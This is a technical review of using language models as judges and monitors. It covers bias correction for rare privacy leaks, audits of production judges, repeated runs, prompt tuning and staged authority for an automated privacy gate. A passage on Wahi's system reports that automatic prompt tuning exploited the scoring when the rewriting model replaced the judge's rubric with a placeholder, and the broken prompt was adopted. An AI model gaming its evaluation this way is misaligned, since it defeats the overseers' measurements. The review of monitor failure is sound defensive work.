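*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correction can fail when a judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. The study tested two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, made the error larger, putting Gemma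 33 points behind with a 95% interval far from zero.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each evaluated model and reporting the difference with an interval. This would have given clear warning in biology but less in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still found a clear gap between two models that were practically tied. A company that replaces its assistant should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the new assistant's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a version of its estimator that lets the judge's error rates vary between regions of the output.

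A high J does not guarantee a useful corrected rate when violations are rare. The company's judge has a J of 0.89, well above any in Fiedler's biology and mathematics comparisons, but a tiny uncertainty about its specificity makes its corrected leak rate almost useless.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to remove the judge's bias is to measure it directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In the running example it might go as follows:

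1. People label 10,000 answers from a random sample of the day's traffic and find 10 leaks, a rate of 0.10%.
2. The judge labels the same 10,000 answers and flags 109 of them, a rate of 1.09%. On this sample the judge's rate is 0.99 percentage points too high.
3. The judge labels the rest of the day's traffic and flags 1.089%.
4. The company subtracts the measured bias from the judge's rate. The result is 0.099%, or about 990 leaks a day.

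As long as the human-labelled answers represent the traffic, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the labels are used to measure how far the judge's rate is off. If the company used its half-and-half gold set in steps 1 and 2, it would subtract the bias measured on a quite different mix of cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works despite that difference in base rates, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer it.

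Plain prediction-powered inference takes the judge's information at full weight even when the judge is noisy. A refinement called PPI++ gives it a weight, λ:

leak rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other traffic − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the procedure above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely those verdicts track the human labels. In the running example it is about 0.08, so the verdicts have little effect on the result.

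Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient possible estimator for yes-or-no labels. Both results assume that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. The 95% margins of error below come from their variance formulas. These margins assume a true figure of 1,000 leaks a day, 10,000 random answers labelled by people, and enough answers labelled by the judge that its flag rate is effectively exact. They are rough because the human-labelled sample contains only about 10 leaks.

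| Method | Judge with specificity 0.99 | Judge with specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±620 | ±620 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2,200 | ±720 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1,960 | ±650 |
| PPI++ | ±600 | ±470 |

With the company's current judge, two of the three methods do much worse than ignoring the judge, and the third does barely better than ignoring it. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would help much more than any change of formula.

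### How many human labels a judge can save

The small gain from PPI++ reflects a limit that applies to other methods too. Dorner and colleagues show that the best possible saving in human labels depends only on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human labels can give at most the precision of n / (1 − r²) human labels alone.

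Their main theorem follows from this. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the multiplier is at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however much traffic it labels. The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels, human-labelled cases chosen at random and an unbiased method. A slightly weaker version holds for judges that give graded scores. In experiments on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged substantially weaker ones.

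For a privacy gate, the assistant's "accuracy" is the share of its answers that contain no leak, which is 99.9%. The judge agrees with the truth on only 99.0% of answers, so the limit applies. When leaks are rare, the limit follows from r² being close to sensitivity times precision. If the judge makes more mistakes than there are leaks, its false alarms must outnumber the leaks it catches, so its precision, and therefore r², is below one half.

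In the running example, sensitivity times precision is 0.90 × 0.083, or about 0.07, so 10,000 human labels are as informative as about 10,800 would be without the judge. That equivalent rises to about 17,400 labels at a specificity of 0.999 and to more than 50,000 at 0.9999. The judge makes fewer mistakes than the assistant only when its specificity exceeds about 0.9991.

The theorem limits how much a judge can help estimate an average, such as the rate of rare violations, but not how useful it can be for blocking individual answers. The company's judge stops 900 leaks a day, even though it contributes almost nothing to counting them.

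The company can also stop choosing answers to label at random and use the judge's flags to decide which ones people read. If about a quarter of the 10,000 labels went to flagged answers and the other 7,700 or so to unflagged ones, the estimate would be about as precise as one from roughly 60,000 random labels. But it would then depend heavily on whether reviewers happened to find one leak or none among the unflagged answers.

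### Whether the judge can stand in for a reviewer

Everything so far assumes that the gold label is correct. When reviewers disagree, the company may prefer to ask whether the judge does the job about as well as one more reviewer would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a statistical test for this. The test doesn't need a settled gold label, but it does need at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, each labelled by several of them.

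The test sets aside each reviewer in turn and compares how well that reviewer and the judge agree with the remaining reviewers. Suppose three reviewers label an answer "block", "block" and "allow", and the judge labels it "block". When the test sets aside the reviewer who said "allow", the judge matches both remaining reviewers and that reviewer matches neither, so the judge scores higher. When it sets aside one of the reviewers who said "block", the judge and that reviewer each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

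Over all the items, the test calculates the share on which the judge did at least as well as the reviewer (ρ_judge) and the share on which the reviewer did at least as well as the judge (ρ_human). Ties count towards both. The null hypothesis, which the judge has to overcome, is

ρ_judge ≤ ρ_human − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test decides whether to reject the hypothesis for each reviewer, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers.

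In their experiments with six models, at least one passed on nine of ten datasets under some prompting method. The models are from GPT-4o's generation and are now old, but it is still instructive that their performance varied within tasks. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

With ε at 0.2, a judge can pass the test while doing clearly worse than the experts. Weak reviewers also make the test easier to pass, which is why Calderon and colleagues ask users to report how well the reviewers agreed. But if reviewers disagree a great deal, the comparison can become too noisy for any judge to pass.

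A more serious problem is that when violations are rare, a judge can pass the test without catching any of them. Suppose three reviewers agree perfectly on 100 answers, five of which are leaks, and the judge allows everything. It ties with each reviewer on 95 answers and loses on five, so ρ_judge is 0.95 and ρ_human is 1. The 0.05 gap is well within the allowance, even with ε at 0.1, so the judge passes against all three reviewers. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for imbalanced labels, and a privacy gate would need either that or a test set with many more leaks. Even then, the company would have to check sensitivity separately.

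The original test suits cases where the same few people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to large teams, which usually split the labelling. It repeatedly draws a set of items, takes several human labels for each and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the labels in the mixed set agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do, within a margin. About 100 items are often enough.

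Both tests pass a judge only if the labels show that it is good enough, so with too few labels it will usually fail. Some screening procedures instead pass a judge unless the data show a problem, so a smaller sample makes it easier to pass. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) keep a candidate judge unless they detect that it agrees with two commercial judges less than those two agree with each other. They point out that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, and that judges with a shared bias can agree with one another and still be wrong. They use the procedure to choose which judges experts should examine next. It is acceptable for that purpose, but a company could not rely on it to approve a gate.

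### Breaking the results down

A judge may catch some kinds of leak more often than others, so its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of leaks, though not on how common leaks are. Suppose that 80 of the company's 100 gold leaks are in English and 20 are in Spanish, and that the judge catches 76 of the English ones and 14 of the Spanish ones. Its sensitivity is 0.95 in English and 0.70 in Spanish, which gives 0.90 overall. If half of the leaks in live traffic are in Spanish, the judge's sensitivity on that traffic is about 0.83.

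False alarms can also be more common in one group without showing up in the overall figure. If a tenth of the traffic is in Spanish, the judge could wrongly block 3% of acceptable Spanish answers and 0.8% of acceptable English ones and still have an overall specificity of about 0.99. Spanish-speaking customers would lose good answers almost four times as often as English-speaking ones.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a standard way of reporting such differences for judges that choose the better of two answers. It reports eight figures instead of a single accuracy figure. Four give the judge's accuracy for each type of error in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an excessive claim or a missing qualification. Three more measure whether the judge still chooses correctly when the answers have a more polished style, when the worse answer is about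 twice as long, and when the two answers swap places. The eighth is the share of correct verdicts for which the judge gave a sound reason.

The seven judges tested differ considerably. On a set of hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly both with and without the padding 85% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. The judges ordinarily make fewer errors than these figures suggest, because the set contains only cases that at least one of the seven had got wrong.

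A second set of 139 hard cases, chosen without reference to the judges' mistakes, gives a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 76%, but was correct in only 37% of the cases where the worse answer left out a necessary qualification. Llama-3.3-70B was correct in 57% of those cases, with an overall accuracy of 68%. Only 30 cases tested for omissions, and the two judges' intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence about which is better at spotting them, but it is a reason not to assume that the judge with the best overall score is best at everything. None of the seven judges is a current model, and Li and colleagues recommend measuring the profiles again as judges change.

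A privacy gate needs different categories. Its judge reads one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap, and the eight conditions do not include language or type of harm. The company would want separate figures for each language it serves, for short and long answers, and for each kind of data revealed, such as addresses, order histories and payment details. The kind of data is especially important because some leaks do more harm than others. A judge that catches every leaked first name but misses half of the leaked addresses could still have an excellent overall score.

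The company can readily adapt the padding test by burying a known leak in a longer answer and checking whether the judge still flags it. It can run the same check on a translated answer. Each comparison uses the same leak in both versions, which removes differences in difficulty between cases, so the company needs fewer cases to find a gap in detection rates.

A length bias shows up as a difference in sensitivity or specificity between long and short answers, and measuring it requires human labels in both groups. Comparing raw flag rates isn't enough, because long answers may get more flags by containing more leaks. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* illustrates the risk of mistaking a real difference for bias with a set of machine-written summaries, in which humans scored longer summaries higher. Adjusting the judge to ignore length made it worse at picking out the best summaries in that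 set.

Small groups are the main obstacle. The 20 Spanish leaks in the example give a 95% interval for sensitivity of 0.48 to 0.86, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it. If the company compares 20 groups, one or two will also probably look unusual by chance. The company could choose a few groups in advance, based on their traffic and the harm a leak would do, and collect about 100 leaks for each. If another group looks bad, reviewers can check it on new cases before anyone rewrites the judge's prompt.

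## What audits of working judges have found

Some companies deploy a judge and evaluate it only after people complain about its flags. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) describe one such case in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*. Their system turns plain-English questions about telecom customers into SQL database queries, and a judge decides whether each query answers the question. The judge's verdicts affect a tool with about 30 daily users and the data used to train the company's own models.

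### A judge that invented a rule

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. Analysts kept finding good queries that it had flagged for reasons that turned out to be wrong. Two of the researchers then labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. It had flagged 148 of the 192 good queries and missed 6 of the 42 bad ones. Its agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.04).

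That figure is partly a product of the sampling, because a set made mostly of a judge's own flags will be full of its false alarms. On 200 other queries, which Liu and colleagues describe as a random draw, the same judge reached 0.42. (Even that draw may not be purely random, since the replacement judge flagged 20% of it but only about 10% of the wider pool.)

About two-thirds of the false flags came from a mistake that Liu and colleagues call grade hallucination. One column of the customer table holds the codes A to E and z, where E means "other" and z means "not provided". When E or z appeared in the results, the judge treated A to D as the only valid grades and rejected the query for including invalid ones, although the question did not require excluding anything. The two-thirds figure is approximate because GPT-4o-mini, the model under audit, also sorted the false flags by cause, and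 its sorting agreed only moderately with the researchers'.

Liu and colleagues first tried to repair the prompt. The best of four new versions left out the result rows, so the judge never saw the codes. The share of good queries it flagged fell from 77% to 7%, but the share of bad queries it missed rose from 14% to 60%, and kappa reached only 0.37. The other three versions also exchanged false flags for misses. Changing the model worked much better:

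| Judge | Kappa, 234 mostly flagged queries | Kappa, 200 other queries | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (the old judge) | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run on the company's own hardware | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The second kappa column is the fairer comparison, because the researchers chose the first set for the old judge's mistakes. Qwen caught all 36 bad queries in the second set and wrongly flagged four good ones. With so few bad queries, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%.

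Qwen costs about 1/300 as much per call as Opus, but the study does not show that it is equally good. On 96 queries where the two disagreed, Qwen was right 57 times and Opus 39 times, a split that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference in kappa runs from 0.20 in favour of Opus to 0.28 in favour of Qwen. The company chose Qwen on cost, which is a reasonable basis for choosing an internal tool but would be a weaker one for a gate that protects home addresses.

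The labels are also a possible weakness, since the people who made them were auditing their own system. However, an outside annotator who saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

### Twenty-one evaluators with too many flags

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and students. Each of its evaluators checks responses for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress or praising weak work too much. They run after a response is sent and block nothing, so a flag takes up an analyst's time but does not affect a customer. Over six months they produced about 140,000 flags, and a second judge could not confirm 94% of them. A vendor's upgrade to the judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

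*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes three fixes. The first is to run the same judge on a case up to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the response. The software stops as soon as one run passes the response, so most cases need only about one call. The second is to choose a model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly judged tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 mostly checked structure and mathematics. The third is to soften the criteria, so that a response fails only if the violation is unambiguous, dominates the response or shows in the response as a whole. For example, a response could fail the old criteria for excessive praise if it contained three praise phrases. The new criteria require at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

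The team tested the changes on 2,482 synthetic cases. The old settings raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6% precision). The new settings raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49%). This is a large improvement for whoever reads the flags, given how rare failures are. But 30 of the 43 correct flags came from one evaluator, which checks for responses that were cut off or malformed. Of the 58 flags from the other 19 evaluators, 13 were correct.

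The before-and-after comparison is also less reliable than it looks. Reviewers used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier flags but checked all 88 later ones by hand, so they may have missed some correct flags the first time. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same cases it used to report the results. The study cannot separate the effects of the three repairs, although going from one run to three cut flags by about 40% in an early trial on three evaluators, and the team's logs suggest that the new criteria accounted for most of the remaining reduction. Five further evaluators, which check responses against long lists of instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases after the team's best efforts.

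To check that the evaluators still caught gross failures under the softer criteria, the team wrote 570 synthetic responses with such failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. With the new settings, the evaluators caught all of them, but an evaluator tested on only 12 responses could have a true catch rate as low as 74%.

We can learn almost nothing about subtle failures from this result, because reviewers dropped borderline cases and any case on which LLM judges disagreed with the human reviewer. The set therefore contains only failures that models recognise easily. Under the new criteria, evaluators should let ambiguous or isolated failures pass, so we should expect them to miss more of those. The team did use some harder cases. It rejected versions of the student-safety evaluator that passed a response ignoring a student's mention of a note written the night before. The company's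 planted leaks for the privacy gate should therefore include some that are hard to detect.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Running a judge several times helps because its verdicts vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its output set to vary as little as possible, and gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) let the output vary more and found that two judges changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that between 2% and 21% of verdicts changed on a second run, depending on the judge's configuration. In all three studies, the judges compared two answers, so a judge that reads one answer at a time may be more or less stable.

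Taking a majority vote over repeated runs does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated across runs of one judge, where 1 means that every run makes the same mistakes. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for those from MiniMax. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, a majority vote of five runs raised accuracy from 46% to only 48%. Voting looked more useful in *Rating Roulette* (2025), where a majority of three runs did better than a single run could be expected to. Voting seems to help more when more of a judge's errors vary between runs. Grade hallucination looks like an error that repeats, so five runs of GPT-4o-mini would probably have rejected most of the same queries.

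MagicSchool's rule requires all five runs to agree on a failure, so it is more likely than a majority vote to miss subtle ones. If each run catches 70% of subtle failures and the runs are independent, all five would agree on only 17% of them. With a correlation of 0.7 between runs, the figure is about 56% under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their rule would not suit front-line moderation. It would also be a poor choice for the privacy gate, where a leak would get through if just one of the five runs missed it.

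For high-stakes runs, Liu and colleagues have GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus all judge each query. If all three agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a person decides. Kappa was 0.79 on the 90% of queries where the models agreed, compared with 0.73 for a majority vote over all queries, so most of the apparent gain came from handing the difficult cases to people.

Different models also tend to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Adding a bad judge can even make a panel worse. When Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini, kappa fell from 0.63 to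 0.57 at best. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and the stronger one was right on 142 of them.

### Fitting a judge's prompt to expert scores

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and legal compliance in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and a judge helps score the results. In one of its strange mistakes, the judge failed the reviewing model for not flagging a stray semicolon in a clause, even though the model had correctly identified the clause's illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal.

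The legal cases record only pass or fail, so Wahi studied the judge's agreement with experts on a different task, scoring the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Six rounds of changes to the prompt gave these results:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
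| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, instead of after | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the criteria achieves little, while asking for the reasons before the score helps. This is plausible because a judge that scores first can use its reasons only to justify the score. But Wahi's round 6 prompt beat the original by only three repositories, in single runs with one family of models. Liu and colleagues saw a similar gain when they told Qwen and Opus to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Kappa rose to 0.79 for both, although the intervals overlap with those of the earlier results.

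Most of the "expert scores" also came from a model. Senior engineers scored 15 repositories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39. The judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 repositories used for tuning but only 52% on the full set. Overfitting probably explains much of the drop, though the change in who supplied the scores may explain some of it.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives a cleaner example of overfitting. The researchers tuned a prompt using DeepSeek's verdicts on 540 human-labelled cases, then tested it on 108 new ones. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while a second judge, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt.

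Wahi wants fixed, deterministic checks beside the judge because automatic tuning exploits flaws in the scoring. In an early version, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The software then couldn't read the judge's output, so it gave every repository a 3. Since 3 was close to the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

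The later system rejects any new prompt that fails to parse or makes too many edits, and no model can overrule the rejection. It also retests each accepted prompt and reverses the change if the results get worse. In about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed a change 13 times. In six of those cases, an LLM reviewer had approved a change that then made performance worse, once cutting a pass rate from 89% to 33%. Wahi does not compare this with a system that lacks the checks, and fixed rules catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. But they need few resources, and the privacy gate needs at least one of them, because if its software treats an unreadable verdict as "allow", a judge that has stopped working will appear to have excellent specificity.

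### Adding examples for small local judges

A company that cannot send its data elsewhere may have to use a small judge. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a laptop, using 49 cases that covered five compliance criteria, including data privacy and resistance to malicious instructions. The system was a research prototype and had not been deployed.

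Adding five labelled examples per criterion to the prompt raised agreement with the human labels by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three of the judges. For the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, overall agreement hardly changed, but it rose by 43.7 points on malicious instructions and fell by 30 points on human oversight, so a team that checked only the overall score would have missed both changes.

The judges were also sensitive to details that should not matter. Each criterion consisted of four yes-or-no questions, and reordering them cut one judge's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Another judge gave reasons that matched its scores in 93% of cases but agreed with the human labels only 51.5% of the time, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

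Using the best judge for each criterion raised agreement to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. But Dussert used the same cases to choose the judges and to score them, which favours the combination. One person labelled all the cases, and there were only nine or ten per criterion, so Dussert puts the uncertainty for each criterion at around 30 percentage points either way. The study shows that small judges can be erratic, but it isn't enough to choose between them.

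### What carries over to other companies

Telling a judge to be stricter or more lenient often reduces one kind of error and increases the other, as it did for GPT-4o-mini. A team that responds to complaints will tend to notice only one of the two. The audits at MagicSchool and the telecom system both began with people reading what the judge had flagged, which exposes false alarms but not the failures it missed.

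Reference labels also caused problems. At Wahi's company, a faulty data import labelled a contract compliant although it lacked the required tax clauses, and the automatic tuning then deleted the correct tax rules from the reviewing model's prompt. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people re-examined 25 apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases, the judge had caught a real error other than the one the label covered.

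The specific numbers are unlikely to hold in other settings. When Liu and colleagues tried their judges on a public set of financial database questions, the share of good queries that Qwen flagged doubled to 7.5%, and for Opus it rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and twentieth on another. We also can't tell from these audits how common bad judges are, because companies are more likely to investigate a judge that is already causing trouble.

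The audit method applies to other settings better than the results do. Liu and colleagues now test each judge against newly labelled cases whenever the database's structure or the model version changes. A company with a few hundred labels of its own can do the same.

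## Giving the judge authority over decisions

Even a judge that does well in an audit has no effect on customers until the company uses its verdicts to make decisions. Promoting an evaluator means giving it more authority over those decisions, and demoting it means taking some away. The company can promote its judge in small steps and gather the evidence for each step while mistakes would still do little harm.

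### Five levels of authority

| Level | Evidence to have first | What can go wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline scoring of stored answers | A settled policy and a gold set | The company chooses a worse assistant because of wrong scores | Score the stored answers again |
| Shadow mode on live traffic | Sensitivity and specificity on the frozen test set | Nobody labels the logged cases, so the company learns only how often the judge flags | Switch it off; customers notice nothing |
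| Flagging for people | Precision on live traffic, and enough reviewers to read the flags | Reviewers follow the judge or stop reading carefully | Send reviewers back to random samples |
| Blocking with appeal | False-positive rates for each language and kind of data, and staff for appeals | Most customers with a wrongly blocked answer never appeal | Turn blocks back into flags and resend the good answers |
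| Blocking alone | Both error rates within limits set in advance, on recent traffic | Nobody notices the wrong blocks | Restore the last approved version or bring back the reviewers |

Even offline scoring can do harm, because companies use the scores to choose between assistants. One of the judges in Fiedler's study scored the more accurate of two models well below the other.

In shadow mode, the judge runs on real traffic, including kinds of question that nobody thought to put in the gold set. The company's judge would log about 10,900 flags on the first day. If people read a random 500 of them, they would find about 40 leaks, which would put precision between 6% and 11%. They would also need to read some of the answers the judge passed, to find leaks it missed. Anthropic has also tested a cheap classifier in shadow mode. A shadow run can't show how people will respond to the verdicts.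 For instance, a customer whose answer the gate blocks may rephrase the question until an answer gets through.

Four reviewers could read the 10,900 answers flagged each day if each answer took ten seconds. The judge alone releases the other 989,000. Most of the flagged answers would be false alarms, so a tired reviewer may well clear a real leak. The company can test for this by mixing in answers whose correct labels it already knows. Timing is a harder problem, because holding each flagged answer until somebody has read it makes the customer wait, perhaps for minutes, while sending the answer first means the review comes too late to prevent a leak.

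Once the judge blocks answers, appeals reveal some of its mistakes, but not a representative sample. If one in twenty customers with a wrongly blocked answer complains, the company will receive about 500 appeals a day and won't hear about the other 9,500 wrong blocks. If Spanish-speaking customers complain less often than English-speaking ones, the appeals will understate the judge's problems in Spanish. Customers also don't appeal when the gate wrongly releases somebody else's address. People therefore still have to read random samples of both blocked and released answers, especially if the company later drops appeals. If the company keeps blocked answers for a while, it can send the good ones later, but it also has to protect the private data in the rest.

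The judge's authority can vary by category. It could block home addresses but only flag first names, or block leaks in English but only flag them in Spanish, where it caught 14 of the 20 gold leaks. How much authority to give it in each category depends on how much harm missed leaks and false alarms do there.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose an answer has probability p of being a leak. Blocking it is a mistake if it is acceptable, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Releasing it is a mistake if it is a leak, so the expected cost of releasing is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

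p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the gate should block an answer with even a 3% chance of being a leak. Only the ratio matters, so the company has to decide how many good answers it would give up to prevent one leaked address, but it doesn't have to put a price on the leak.

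The company's judge outputs only "block" or "allow", and 8.3% of the answers it flags are leaks. Blocking all of them is worthwhile if a missed leak does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked answer. The table counts the harm of one wrongly blocked answer as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold for p | Daily cost with no gate | Daily cost if the judge blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5,000 | 10,490 |
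| 50 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 14,990 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 500,000 | 59,990 |

In the first row, which might describe first names, the company would be better off with no gate. In the other two rows, the same judge with the same error rates is well worth using.

The formula applies when the gate can only block or release an answer. If it can also send the answer to a reviewer who is always right, review is the best choice whenever its expected loss is lower than that of both blocking and releasing. With a loss of 50 for a miss and 0.2 for a review, the gate should release answers below a probability of 0.004, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to a reviewer. If the loss from a review, including the customer's wait, is more than about 0.98, review is never the best choice. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the theory behind such rules to work by Chow in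 1970.

### Why a judge's confidence is not a probability

These thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that about 2% of answers scored 0.02 are leaks. A score can be calibrated on the gold set and still be badly wrong on live traffic. In a gold set that is half leaks, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the answer is a leak. In live traffic there are 999 acceptable answers for every leak, so the same evidence gives odds of only 19 to 999, or about 2%. A cut-off of 2% in live traffic therefore corresponds to a gold-set score of about 0.95. A team that used 0.02 on the gold-set scale would block answers with about a 1 in 49,000 chance of being leaks.

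A judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked three models which of two texts people would prefer and how confident they were. Their stated confidence was much too high on average, and it barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. A standard measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.55. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) ran a similar test with four open models on three datasets, and stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50 every time.

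All of these models are old now, but there is some reason to expect newer models to have the same problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components inside language models. These components respond to the answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that judges' confidence significantly overstated their accuracy.

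A company can correct confidence scores that are too high by checking them against human labels. Meta does this before using a model's confidence to decide whether a person should see a case. But if right and wrong verdicts come with the same stated confidence, correction will only give every verdict the same probability. The probability that a model assigns to its verdict token is usually a better starting point. It scored between 0.66 and 0.80 in the *SCOPE* tests, though it isn't available for every commercial model. A correction fitted on one kind of task may also fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies this problem.

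The most direct check for the privacy gate is to label live answers whose scores are close to the proposed cut-off. If 10 out of 500 are leaks, the estimated probability of a leak is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. Those limits correspond to cost ratios of roughly 90 and 26. Few companies will know their own ratio more precisely than that, so 500 labels may be enough.

### Letting the judge decide only some cases

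A judge can also decide the cases where it is reliable and pass on the rest. Jung and colleagues let it give a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and they choose the threshold to guarantee that

P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreements that the user will tolerate. The threshold comes from a few hundred human-labelled cases, which might be unrepresentative by bad luck, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

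Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. The company starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, each time calculating an upper bound on the rate of disagreement. At one step, the judge would decide 200 of the labelled cases and disagree with people on 12. The observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 8.8%, so the company can lower the threshold further. At a later step, the judge would decide 300 and disagree on 27. The observed rate is 9%, still under the 10% target, but the bound is about 11.5%, so the company goes back to the last threshold that passed. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed rate alone in tests on summaries, they met the target in 48% to 79% of runs, depending on the model. The full method, which uses the bound, met it in 91%.

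The guarantee holds even when the measure of confidence is poor, but the judge then decides few cases. To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues show the judge a few examples of one person's choices, ask for a verdict, repeat this with other people's examples and average the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than half. They also arrange models in a cascade, where a cheap judge passes the cases in which its confidence is low to a more expensive one.

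On chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade decided 63% of cases, and GPT-4-turbo handled only about a sixth of the evaluations. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case when the judge imitated five people, but a third less when it imitated one, and with one it still decided 61% of cases. The cases it left undecided were also harder for people, who agreed with each other 82% of the time on those and 90% on the decided ones.

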